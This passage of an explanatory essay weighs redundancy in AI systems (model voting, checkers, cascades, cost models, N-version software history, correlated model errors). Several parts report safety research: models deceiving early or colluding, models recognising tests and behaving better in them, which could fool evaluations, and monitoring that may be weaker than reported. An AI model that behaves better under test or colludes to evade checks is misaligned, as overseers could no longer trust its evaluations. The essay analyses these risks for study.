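| AI feedback | An AI rates outputs using written principles | All except cost |
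| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except early deception (cost unclear) |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Cost (extreme ability and collusion unclear) |
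| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train on the combined result | Cost, bad generalisation |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share the most weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six conditions, so by this analysis a developer who already uses one gains no new protection from the other. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Scientist AI and representation engineering share no weaknesses, but Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than current models, at least at first. Dung and Mai think it would need public funding because companies would fear falling behind.

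Bad generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI. This fits Lindsey's judgement that alignment training often generalises poorly, and probably makes bad generalisation the most important shared weakness in the table.

The analysis can't show how often the techniques would fail together. Two of them might both generalise badly but in different situations, so each could still catch the other's failures. A shared entry in the table is therefore a reason to suspect a common failure, but nobody could calculate a shared fraction from it. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. In their table, Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification as not vulnerable to early deception or collusion, but they warn in their discussion that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. If so, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two. They call their results exploratory and say the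 analysis covers only a sample of techniques and failures.

All seven techniques work through a model's training or design. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and similar measures, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently. AI control researchers, for example, design safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to undermine them.

### When risk is low because ability is limited

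A developer assessing its own models has to combine evidence about what they can do, what they aim for and what the safeguards would stop. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations, from pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally. Anthropic judges that its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or context-dependent. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, so the risk depends heavily on whether such misalignment exists.

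Anthropic considers severe misalignment of this kind very unlikely, based on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models' alignment. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion therefore relies on redundancy among them, and it has the same weakness as other redundant systems.

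Suppose each of the four lines of evidence would wrongly clear a misaligned model one time in five. If these errors were independent, all four would clear it only 0.16% of the time. If half of the errors had a common cause, all four would clear it about 10% of the time. One possible common cause is that models recognise tests and behave better in them, which could affect both the current tests and the record of earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

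METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

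This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change before publication. They disagree with Anthropic about why the risk is low, which affects how long that conclusion will hold. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again found that catastrophic risk was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

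A buyer can limit what a model is able to do in a particular system, even though they can't make the model itself less capable. If software outside the model prevents an agent from issuing refunds, no copy of the agent can issue a wrong one. The limit makes the agent less useful, since someone else has to handle the refunds.

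## Price the two routes

A safeguard that lowers the failure rate can still be a bad purchase, because extra runs, checkers and human reviewers cost money that might buy a better model instead. Software engineers argued about a similar choice long before language models, when they debated whether to pay three teams for three programs or one team for a single, better program.

### One program or three on the same budget

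*Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on software engineering research, puts the cost of N separately written versions at about N times the cost of one. In *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini describe a dispute over whether the extra versions are worth the cost. Opponents claim that better engineering of a single version would bring similar benefits with less cost and complexity. Supporters object that this is unproven. Popov and Strigini think the dispute can't be resolved without an agreed way to estimate how much diversity helps in a given case.

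Sha (2001) studied how a program's reliability depends on its complexity and on the resources available for developing it. The University of Illinois slides based on Sha's work start from three premises. Complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits the first two is

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where R is the probability that the program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Doubling the effort halves the failure rate per hour, so each further halving takes twice as much effort as the one before.

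If three teams split a budget of E equally, each gets E/3, so each team's program fails three times as often as a single program built with the whole budget would. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, Sha concluded that spending everything on one version is almost always better, even if the faults are uncorrelated.

The formula supports that conclusion only for fairly unreliable programs or long missions. Suppose that a program with the full budget fails on average once in 1,000 hours, and that a program that fails stays down for the rest of the mission. If the three cheaper programs fail independently, the comparison looks like this:

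| Length of mission | One version fails | Majority of three cheaper versions fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.0% | 0.26% |
| 45 hours | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100 hours | 9.5% | 16.7% |

If failures are independent, splitting the budget across three versions works better than spending it all on one whenever the single version would fail less than about 4.4% of the time. Most programs that anyone would trust with a critical job fail less often than that, so by this formula three versions are usually the better choice.

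Shared failures are a better argument for a single version. If a fraction β of the cheap versions' failures are shared, the vote fails with a probability of at least about 3βp, where p is the failure probability of the single version. Once β exceeds a third, this is more than p, so the vote is always less reliable than the single version, however reliable the programs are.

Both limits depend on how much extra effort helps. The next table repeats the calculation for cases where tripling the effort helps less or more than in Sha's formula.

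| Tripling the effort divides the failure rate by | With independent failures, splitting wins if one version fails less than | Splitting never wins if the shared fraction exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 15% of the time | 58% |
| 3 (Sha's formula) | 4.4% | 33% |
| 9 | 0.44% | 11% |

The experiments with the interceptor program allow a rough comparison. Voting among three of the students' programs had a redundancy gain of about 19. By Sha's formula, giving one student three times the effort would have reduced failures only threefold, so three programs seem better. For the coding agents' programs, the gain was at most 3, so putting all the effort into one program would have been at least as good, if the formula holds for agents at all.

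### Why the costs differ for AI

Copying a trained model costs nothing. Running it three times doesn't divide the effort that went into building it, and each run has the full quality of the original, so Sha's main objection to splitting the budget no longer applies. Instead, the buyer pays for inference, the computing needed to run the model, on every task.

Using different models doesn't require new development spending, because competing companies have already built them. All of Chen's published experiments together cost about $270 in model calls. Testing whether a mixture of models helps is now far cheaper than hiring even one extra team of programmers.

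A developer pays for better training once and can spread the cost over every later use. Suppose that voting adds $0.02 to each task, and that $20,000 of extra training would lower the failure rate by the same amount. Training becomes cheaper after a million tasks. If a company replaces its model after 300,000 tasks, the training costs almost $0.07 per task, more than three times as much as voting. For a developer whose customers run a billion tasks, the same training costs 0.002 cents per task. A developer and a small customer can therefore reasonably choose different routes for the same model and the same kind of failure.

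Redundancy can also cause delay. The runs that vote can happen in parallel, so the system waits only for the slowest one, but a checker can't start until there is an output to check. If a minute of waiting costs $1, a five-second check adds about $0.08 to a task, which can be more than the price of running the models. The delay hardly matters for work that runs overnight.

### Putting a price on failure

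The simplest way to combine price and accuracy is to divide one by the other. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost of a correct answer as

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that it succeeds.

A model that costs $0.01 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.02, because a user needs two attempts on average. Erol and colleagues compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025, with a human expert available whenever the expert was cheaper. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The small model was cheap to run, but the expert had to do most of the work.

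Majority voting rarely improved accuracy enough to justify its cost, as measured by cost-of-pass. But this measure treats the cost of running a failed attempt as the only loss. That works for mathematical proofs, where a program rejects wrong attempts and the model tries again, but not for a wrong refund that nobody notices until the customer complains. Erol and colleagues accept that heavy penalties for errors could change their conclusion about voting.

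Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, include those penalties. Their expected cost per task is

running cost + price of delay × time taken + price of error × failure rate + price of abstention × share of tasks left unanswered.

The price of error is the amount a user would pay to avoid one failure. As an example, Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for a medical diagnosis. They put the average malpractice payout at $500,000, the chance that a given diagnosis leads to a lawsuit at one in 100,000, and the chance that it is wrong at one in 100. Two thirds of lawsuits follow a real error, so the probability that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit is

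(2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,500,

and the expected payout per error is about $333. This leaves out the harm to the patient, so it measures the hospital's legal exposure and not the full cost of the mistake. Even so, it is hundreds or thousands of times the cost of a typical model call.

With costs like these, Zellinger and Thomson recommend the most powerful model available. They tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on hard mathematics questions. These models were worth their higher price once an error cost more than $0.01, or more than $10 when a minute of delay cost $10. The models are dated, but the calculation is easy to repeat with new ones.

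#### A worked example

Suppose a small model costs $0.01 per task and fails 2% of the time, while a better one costs $0.05 and fails 0.5% of the time. Each failure costs $10 with either model. Ordinary code counts the votes at no significant cost.

| Option | Running cost | Failure rate | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model | $0.01 | 2% | $0.21 |
| One better model | $0.05 | 0.5% | $0.10 |
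| Three small models, independent failures | $0.03 | 0.12% | $0.04 |
| Three small models, a fifth of failures shared | $0.03 | 0.48% | $0.08 |
| Three small models, two fifths shared | $0.03 | 0.84% | $0.11 |
| Three better models, independent failures | $0.15 | 0.01% | $0.15 |

The single small model is the worst option in the table when the cost of failures is included, even though it has the lowest cost-of-pass, at about $0.01 per correct answer compared with $0.05 for the better model.

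A vote among three small models is cheaper than one run of the better model as long as the shared fraction is below about 32%. Voting with three better models wastes money here even if their failures are independent, because the two extra runs cost $0.10 and can save at most $0.05.

The best option also depends on the price of a failure, as the same two models show at other prices.

| Shared fraction | One small model is cheapest | Three small models are cheapest | One better model is cheapest |
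|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below $1.31 per failure | Above $1.31 | Never |
| 40% | Below $1.73 | $1.73 to $5.85 | Above $5.85 |
| 80% | Below $2.67 | Never | Above $2.67 |

In the middle row, voting is the best choice only when failures are moderately expensive. If failures are cheap, extra runs aren't worth buying. If they are very expensive, the shared failures that voting can't remove cost more than the better model does. Voting remains the best choice as failures become more expensive only if it fails less often than the better model.

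Measuring the shared fraction also costs money. A sample of 1,000 tasks would contain only about 20 failures per model, too few to distinguish confidently between a shared fraction of one fifth and one of two fifths. With 10,000 tasks there would be about 200, and three small models could run them for $300. If the shared fraction were a fifth, choosing the vote over the better model would recover that $300 within about 13,000 tasks. But grading 10,000 outputs may cost far more than producing them, so the test makes most sense when a program can do the grading.

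#### The cost of false alarms

A checker's running cost is often small compared with the cost of handling what it rejects. If we add a checker to the small model at $0.01 per task, with the 10% miss rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a person has to handle the 6.7% of outputs it rejects. Failures that get through still cost $0.02 per task on average.

If each review costs $2, the reviews add $0.13 per task and the whole system costs $0.17. This is cheaper than using the small model alone but more expensive than buying the better model. At $0.50 per review, the total falls to about $0.07, which makes the checker the cheaper route. The two routes break even at about $0.90 per review, which buys less than two minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour. Since most of the rejected outputs are good, lowering the false-alarm rate may save more than catching a few extra errors.

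### What redundancy has cost in practice

Token prices are only a starting point for these calculations. A Princeton University page, *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, lists the small open model at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, a task with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs about $0.004, and running it three times to take a vote costs just over a cent. A model that often retries or writes long answers can cost several times more than an estimate based on its token price alone.

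Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, ran ten models on 40 tasks, six times each. GPT-OSS-120B completed 33% of its attempts at $0.018 each, and Kimi K2.6 completed 42% at $0.163 each. Kimi cost nine times as much per attempt and seven times as much per completed task. This is a vendor's own test, and its costs exclude any harm from failed attempts. By the arithmetic in the worked example, Kimi's higher success rate would justify its price if a failure cost more than about $1.60.

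The developers of MAKER, the system that voted on each of a million steps, chose their model by estimating the cost of the whole run. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, that estimate is approximately

c × s × k / (v(2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of a call, s the number of steps, k the required lead in votes, v the share of replies that are usable, and p the probability that a usable reply is correct. GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest token price of the proprietary models and o3-mini the lowest error rate, but GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost. The open model GPT-OSS-20B would have been cheaper still, but the developers found the service that hosted it less dependable.

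They also suggest a shortcut, choosing the model with the lowest c/p. This can mislead because a less accurate model also needs a larger lead. The million-step task takes about ten calls per step at 90% accuracy and about three at 99.9%. The more accurate model is therefore cheaper even at three times the price per call, but someone using the shortcut would choose it only if its price were less than 11% higher.

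The developers estimated that more expensive reasoning models would have cost more than the vote, even with no errors and only one call per step. Each step is so easy that a small model gets it right 99.9% of the time, so paying for a million calls to a reasoning model makes little sense.

On whole questions, extra runs have often brought no improvement. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested models on 3,076 medical exam questions. A vote of twelve models multiplied the cost but scored 88.0%, slightly below the best single model's 88.3%. Choosing the larger of two models from the same provider raised accuracy by 8.7 points on average. But many hospitals can't send patient data to an outside company, so they may have to use whatever model fits on their own machines.

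Small models have done better in combination when the system could recognise a good output. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters each proposed improvements to a program, and the system looked for new best versions. The group cost a total of $1.42 per competition. It did 16.7% better than a model with 70 billion parameters and came within 7.1% of one with 122 billion. It found new best programs less often than the largest model (1.4 per 100 attempts against 4.5), but made up for this by writing five cheap programs in each round. The group was not significantly better than its best member, but a buyer wouldn't have known in advance which member that was.

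*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) used a judge model to identify which instructions an answer had violated, so that a group of small models could correct it. On 541 instruction-following prompts, the group scored 5.81 points higher than the best single model. It used more tokens than a large model but cost less than GPT-5.4 because its tokens were cheaper.

Having a model criticise and rewrite its own answer seems to work less well than taking a vote over repeated runs at the same cost. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared the two methods using the same number of tokens. In six comparisons with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, self-criticism scored 3.6 to 6.3 points lower, although only three of the differences were statistically significant.

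### Buying a second opinion only where it helps

So far, every task has received the same number of runs, but most tasks don't need a second. In breast cancer screening, two radiologists traditionally read every scan, although the vast majority show no cancer. A Swedish trial of 105,934 women tested whether AI could identify which scans needed both readers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The software rated each scan's risk and helped the radiologists find cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each scan with low or intermediate risk, and two read each scan with high risk.

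| | Two readers for every scan | AI chose one or two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The trial's interim results showed a 44% reduction in reading work, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer, so using one reader instead of two for most scans accounts for essentially all of the reduction.

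The software could give a low rating to a scan that shows a cancer, and so remove the second reader where one was needed. If this had happened often, the AI group should have had more cancers appear between screenings. It had slightly fewer, though the difference was small enough to be chance. We can't tell from the trial how much of the better detection came from assigning second readers to the right scans, because the software also helped the radiologists in the AI group read the scans.

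A vote among models can save money in a similar way without any risk score. The system runs two models first and calls the third only if they disagree, since a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. In the worked example with a fifth of failures shared, the first two disagree on about 3% of tasks, so the average number of runs falls from 3 to 2.03 and the expected cost from $0.078 to $0.068. The outputs don't change. With two fifths shared, the cost falls to $0.104, almost the same as the better model's. The only drawback is that disputed tasks take twice as long.

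Voting only on selected prompts could save more computing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested votes of five runs with very small models and found that voting replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts. In one setting, this made voting three percentage points less accurate than a single run. A perfect rule for when to vote would have been more accurate than voting every time, while using 23% to 30% of the computing. No real rule can match this, because it would have to know whether the first answer is right.

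#### Calling the better model only when needed

In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes the task to a better one if its confidence score is low. Suppose the small model in the worked example passes on 10% of tasks, including 80% of those it would get wrong, and the better model fails on a fifth of the tasks the small one gets wrong. The cascade then costs about $0.09 per task, slightly less than using the better model for everything. If the small model passes on only half of the tasks it would get wrong, the cost rises to $0.14. It needs to pass on about 72% of them for the cascade to break even.

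This may explain why Zellinger and Thomson found that a large model alone usually beat a cascade once an error cost as little as $0.10. The main exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which remained the better choice even when each error cost up to $10,000, although that model did comparatively poorly alone. The result suggests choosing the first model for how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if another model is more accurate.

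Chen tested this dependence with GPT-5-nano as the small model and Claude Opus 4.8 as the better one. The system measured confidence by how much five runs of the small model agreed. It was about 12 percentage points more accurate than a system that spent the same amount but picked tasks for the better model at random. When Chen added noise until the confidence signal was almost worthless, the advantage shrank to about one point.

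Some tasks are too hard for either model and should go to a person. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) tests a system in which the small model can send such tasks away immediately, without calling the larger one. This works because the two models' errors are correlated, so the small model's uncertainty also helps predict where the larger one will fail. The same correlation makes a vote between models less valuable. On average, early abstention cut costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while the share of unanswered tasks rose by 4.1%. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on what it costs to have a person answer the extra tasks.

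## Ask how each route scales as models improve

A cost comparison holds only for the models tested. A company that builds a voting system now will probably run it on next year's models, which should fail less often, and the gain from redundancy may be quite different by then. The gain keeps growing as models improve if their failures are independent, but soon levels off if the fraction of failures they share stays fixed. That fraction can also change, and software engineers were already arguing in the 1990s about whether it would rise or fall.

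### Several ordinary versions or one good one

The software engineer Les Hatton made the best-known case for redundancy in *N-version design versus one good version* (1997). He argued that several diverse versions of a program are more reliable than one "good" version and cost less in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. Airbus had used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to a 2001 survey by Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing thought that keeping teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps prevent mistakes in the requirements.

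Hatton compared two alternatives to a single ordinary version of a program, which were a vote among three ordinary versions and one state-of-the-art version. Hatton accepted that versions don't fail independently, but still thought the vote would reduce the failure rate by a larger factor, making three ordinary versions the better choice. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, links this conclusion to developers' inability to make a really good version.

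Some evidence supports that view. Testing tends to expose first the faults that cause the most failures, so later repairs help less. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the known faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program had to fail 19 times less often than average to match the vote. Some programs did, but a developer who commissions only one can't know whether it will be that reliable.

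Hatton claimed that the advantage of using several versions grows as the required reliability increases. For this to be true, the gain from redundancy must grow as the versions improve, though it can grow more slowly than it would if the versions failed independently.

### Two sets of data, two trends

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this claim against published data. They simulated a better development process by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs one at a time, recalculating the average failure rates each time. The table shows some of their results.

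| Worst programs removed | One program fails, per million inputs | Majority of three fails, per million inputs | Redundancy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 36.7 | 19 |
| 4 | 191 | 25.8 | 7 |
| 7 | 101 | 5.4 | 19 |
| 10 | 58 | 1.0 | 59 |
| 12 | 31 | 1.3 | 25 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.22 | 54 |
| 17 | 6.7 | 0 | no failures |

The gain first fell from 19 to 7, because removing four of the worst programs cut the average program's failure rate by 73% but the vote's by only 30%. The worst programs often failed where the others were right, so the others could outvote them. The gain then rose unevenly, and Littlewood and colleagues count the overall rise as support for Hatton.

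The highest figures depend on very few failures. When twelve programs remained, the gain was 92, and the published rates imply that two programs failed together on only four inputs. The next program removed had failed about 71 times, never together with any of the other eleven, and without it the gain fell to 54. Removing one more left no joint failures.

The NASA-led experiment with 20 versions produced different results. Its researchers ran each version on about 900,000 inputs, with simulated sensor failures that put the programs in six states.

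| One version fails | Majority of three fails | Redundancy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | 0.0018% | 2.1 |
| 0.007% | 0.0017% | 4.3 |
| 0.008% | 0.0017% | 4.9 |
| 0.05% | 0.014% | 3.4 |
| 0.6% | 0.010% | 64 |
| 2.9% | 0.24% | 12 |

In this experiment, the gain was lowest where the versions were most reliable. It ranged from 2 to 64, which may explain why published estimates of the average gain disagree so much.

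Neither data set shows what happens when developers improve a program. The first compares different selections of programs, and the second compares the same programs on different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues accept this criticism, but they cite a simulation by Djambazov and Popov in which failures became more dependent as reliability grew. They conclude that it is very hard to predict which trend a project will follow, so Hatton's general claim is not trustworthy. This seems right, although Hatton may still have been right about many particular projects.

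### Why the trend can go either way

The direction depends on which failures an improvement removes. Suppose each of three components fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures affect all three at once. The next table compares three ways of improving the components.

| Improvement | One component fails | Majority of three fails | Redundancy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.124% | 8.1 |
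| All failures become ten times rarer | 0.1% | 0.010% | 9.8 |
| Only separate failures become ten times rarer | 0.19% | 0.100% | 1.9 |
| Only shared failures become ten times rarer | 0.91% | 0.034% | 27 |

If only separate failures become rarer, a single component's failure rate falls by about 80%, but the vote's falls by only 20%. If only shared failures become rarer, a single component hardly improves, but the vote becomes more than three times as reliable. An upgrade could therefore look excellent on a benchmark that tests one model at a time but barely help a buyer who uses a voting system.

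Ron and colleagues had coding agents write programs to the same specification that Knight and Leveson had given their students. The agents' programs failed about half as often on average as the students' programs, but a vote of three agent programs failed more than three times as often as a vote of three student programs.

Past results don't provide a rule for predicting the gain either. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, illustrate this with pairs of Knight and Leveson's programs, one from each university, where the pair fails only if both programs do. The average pair failed on about 11 inputs per million, which is 30 times as often as it would if the programs failed independently, and 64 times less often than the average program. If both universities' programs became 100 times more reliable, a pair would fail about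 once in a billion inputs if the factor of 30 stayed the same, but about once in ten million if the factor of 64 did. There is no theory for choosing which factor, if either, to carry over.

The gain may also become less predictable as components improve. Popov and colleagues contrast a complex product that could have many small faults with a simple, very reliable one that could have only a few. Two versions of the complex product will each have some faults, but will probably share few of them. With the simple product, the gain depends on whether both versions happen to share one of the few likely faults.

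### Do better models share more errors?

Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models' errors become more alike as the models improve. A fair comparison has to allow for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. One standard measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

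where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each option. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as capabilities increased.

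Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, the average for 71 models was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing. According to their regression, two models from different companies agree on about 60% of their joint errors if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only 2 points. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, higher accuracy made less difference, about 5 points, while a shared architecture added almost 8.

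By contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found in their programming study that stronger models differed more from one another. The results may conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured different things. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and its writer probably meant some of them to be tempting. A program can go wrong in far more ways. Nogueira and colleagues also counted a shared failure whenever two programs failed the same test, even if their outputs differed.

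Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend on multiple-choice tests. Suppose that 3% of the keys are wrong and that good models answer those questions correctly. The test then records a shared error on each of those questions. These false errors make up at most 7.5% of the recorded errors for a model marked wrong on 40% of questions, but half for a model marked wrong on 6%.

Even a real increase in similarity between models doesn't have to reduce the gain from redundancy. Suppose a system runs two models, accepts their answer if they agree, and otherwise asks a person, who always answers correctly. It fails only when both models give the same wrong answer.

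| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model fails | 40% | 10% |
| Both fail | 20% | 3% |
| Same wrong answer, when both fail | 50% | 80% |
| Same wrong answer, out of all questions | 10% | 2.4% |
| Redundancy gain | 4 | 4.2 |

When both models in a pair are wrong, the stronger two give the same wrong answer more often than the weaker two. The stronger models also fail together three times as often as they would if their errors were independent, compared with 1.25 times for the weaker pair, yet the gain from redundancy is about the same for both pairs.

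The evidence for convergence covers far more models than the programming study, which tested twelve mostly small ones, but most of it comes from multiple-choice questions and models that are now dated. It is reasonable to expect next year's models to give more identical wrong answers on questions with fixed options, but nobody can yet say how this will affect the gain from redundancy on other work.

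#### Keeping a model judge up to date

Similarity also affects systems in which one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

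Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a judge that grades other models against its own answers. Such a judge overrates most models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. It underrates stronger models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Upgrading the worker but keeping the old judge can therefore increase false alarms. If the judge is right on 80% of questions and the new worker on 95%, the judge will reject correct answers on at least 15% of questions. A program that checks outputs by fixed rules doesn't have this problem.

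### Errors that change from run to run

Different models may be converging, but repeated runs of the same model can still differ. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes between runs. Averaging the probabilities from E runs changes the total to

error = bias² + variance/E.

If variance makes up a fraction v of the error in one run, averaging can reduce the error by a factor of at most 1/(1−v). The rest of the error is bias, which averaging can't remove, just as voting can't remove errors that all the runs share. When v is 80%, averaging five runs reduces the error by a factor of 2.8, and the limit is 5. When v is 20%, five runs reduce it by a factor of 1.2, and the limit is 1.25.

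The researchers tested this on graduate-level science questions, using 320 answers to each from OpenAI's o4-mini. As they averaged more answers, up to 32 at a time, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, and the bias stayed the same.

They then examined how v changes with model size, using Alibaba's Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, v stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. As models grow, extra runs may therefore remain useful on hard questions but lose their usefulness on easy ones. This could hurt systems like MAKER, which vote on many easy steps, but general-knowledge questions are only a rough guide to how models behave on such steps.

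Errors varied more on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions, and this effect was clearer than that of model size. When the researchers split the answers to each question by reasoning length, the longer half also had more variable errors, but similar accuracy.

A high v doesn't guarantee that a vote will help. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 40% of runs. Variance makes up 40% of its squared error, and averaging many runs reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.36, but a majority vote over many runs would almost always choose the wrong answer. Averaging is also impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't return to the same starting point and try again.

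Hägele and colleagues expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had well-defined targets. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias would dominate as other errors shrink. Running the model more times would not remove that bias, so a developer would have to correct the training.

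### Several small models against one larger model

Redundancy can also begin during training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how to train the best language model from a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, and measured each model's loss on new text. Loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next.

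With the usual settings, larger models eventually got worse because they fitted the training text too closely. The researchers corrected this with much stronger regularization, which discourages such overfitting. The loss then followed the formula

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 3.60 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion. However large the model becomes, the formula never goes below 3.43.

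The alternative was an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the text. The system averaged their predictions for each next token. An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. As the ensemble grew, its loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 after the researchers tuned the training for a large ensemble. A loss of 3.27 instead of 3.43 means the system gives the correct next token about 17% more probability, on a geometric average.

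The best settings for a large ensemble let each member fit the training text more closely than the best settings for a single model, which may help members learn different things. A developer who selects models one at a time could therefore reject those that would work best together.

This is strong evidence for redundancy where text is scarce and computing is plentiful. It is weaker evidence for a buyer choosing between finished models, because a larger commercial model may also have learned from more or better data. The limits are extrapolations, though repeating the single-model runs with other random seeds changed the estimate by at most 0.02. A lower loss on web text also doesn't show how much less often an agent will fail at its tasks.

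An ensemble can also be distilled into a single model. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight models of that size and kept 83% of the improvement. The single model still beat the predicted limit for one trained in the ordinary way. A developer can therefore pay for redundancy once, during training, and sell a single model that costs no more to run. If many developers do this, the next single model may already include part of the benefit that buyers now get from averaging several models.

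### Deciding now about next year's models

A growing redundancy gain doesn't necessarily make redundancy more valuable. If one run fails with probability p and the gain is g, voting saves

price of a failure × p × (1 − 1/g) − cost of the extra runs

on each task. As p falls, there is less left to save. The following example assumes that a failure costs $10, that each run costs $0.01, and that next year's model fails a quarter as often as this year's at the same price.

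| | One run fails | Redundancy gain | Vote of three saves per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 2% | 4 | $0.13 |
| Next year, gain grows | 0.5% | 16 | $0.027 |
| Next year, gain stays the same | 0.5% | 4 | $0.018 |
| Next year, gain shrinks | 0.5% | 1.5 | −$0.003 |

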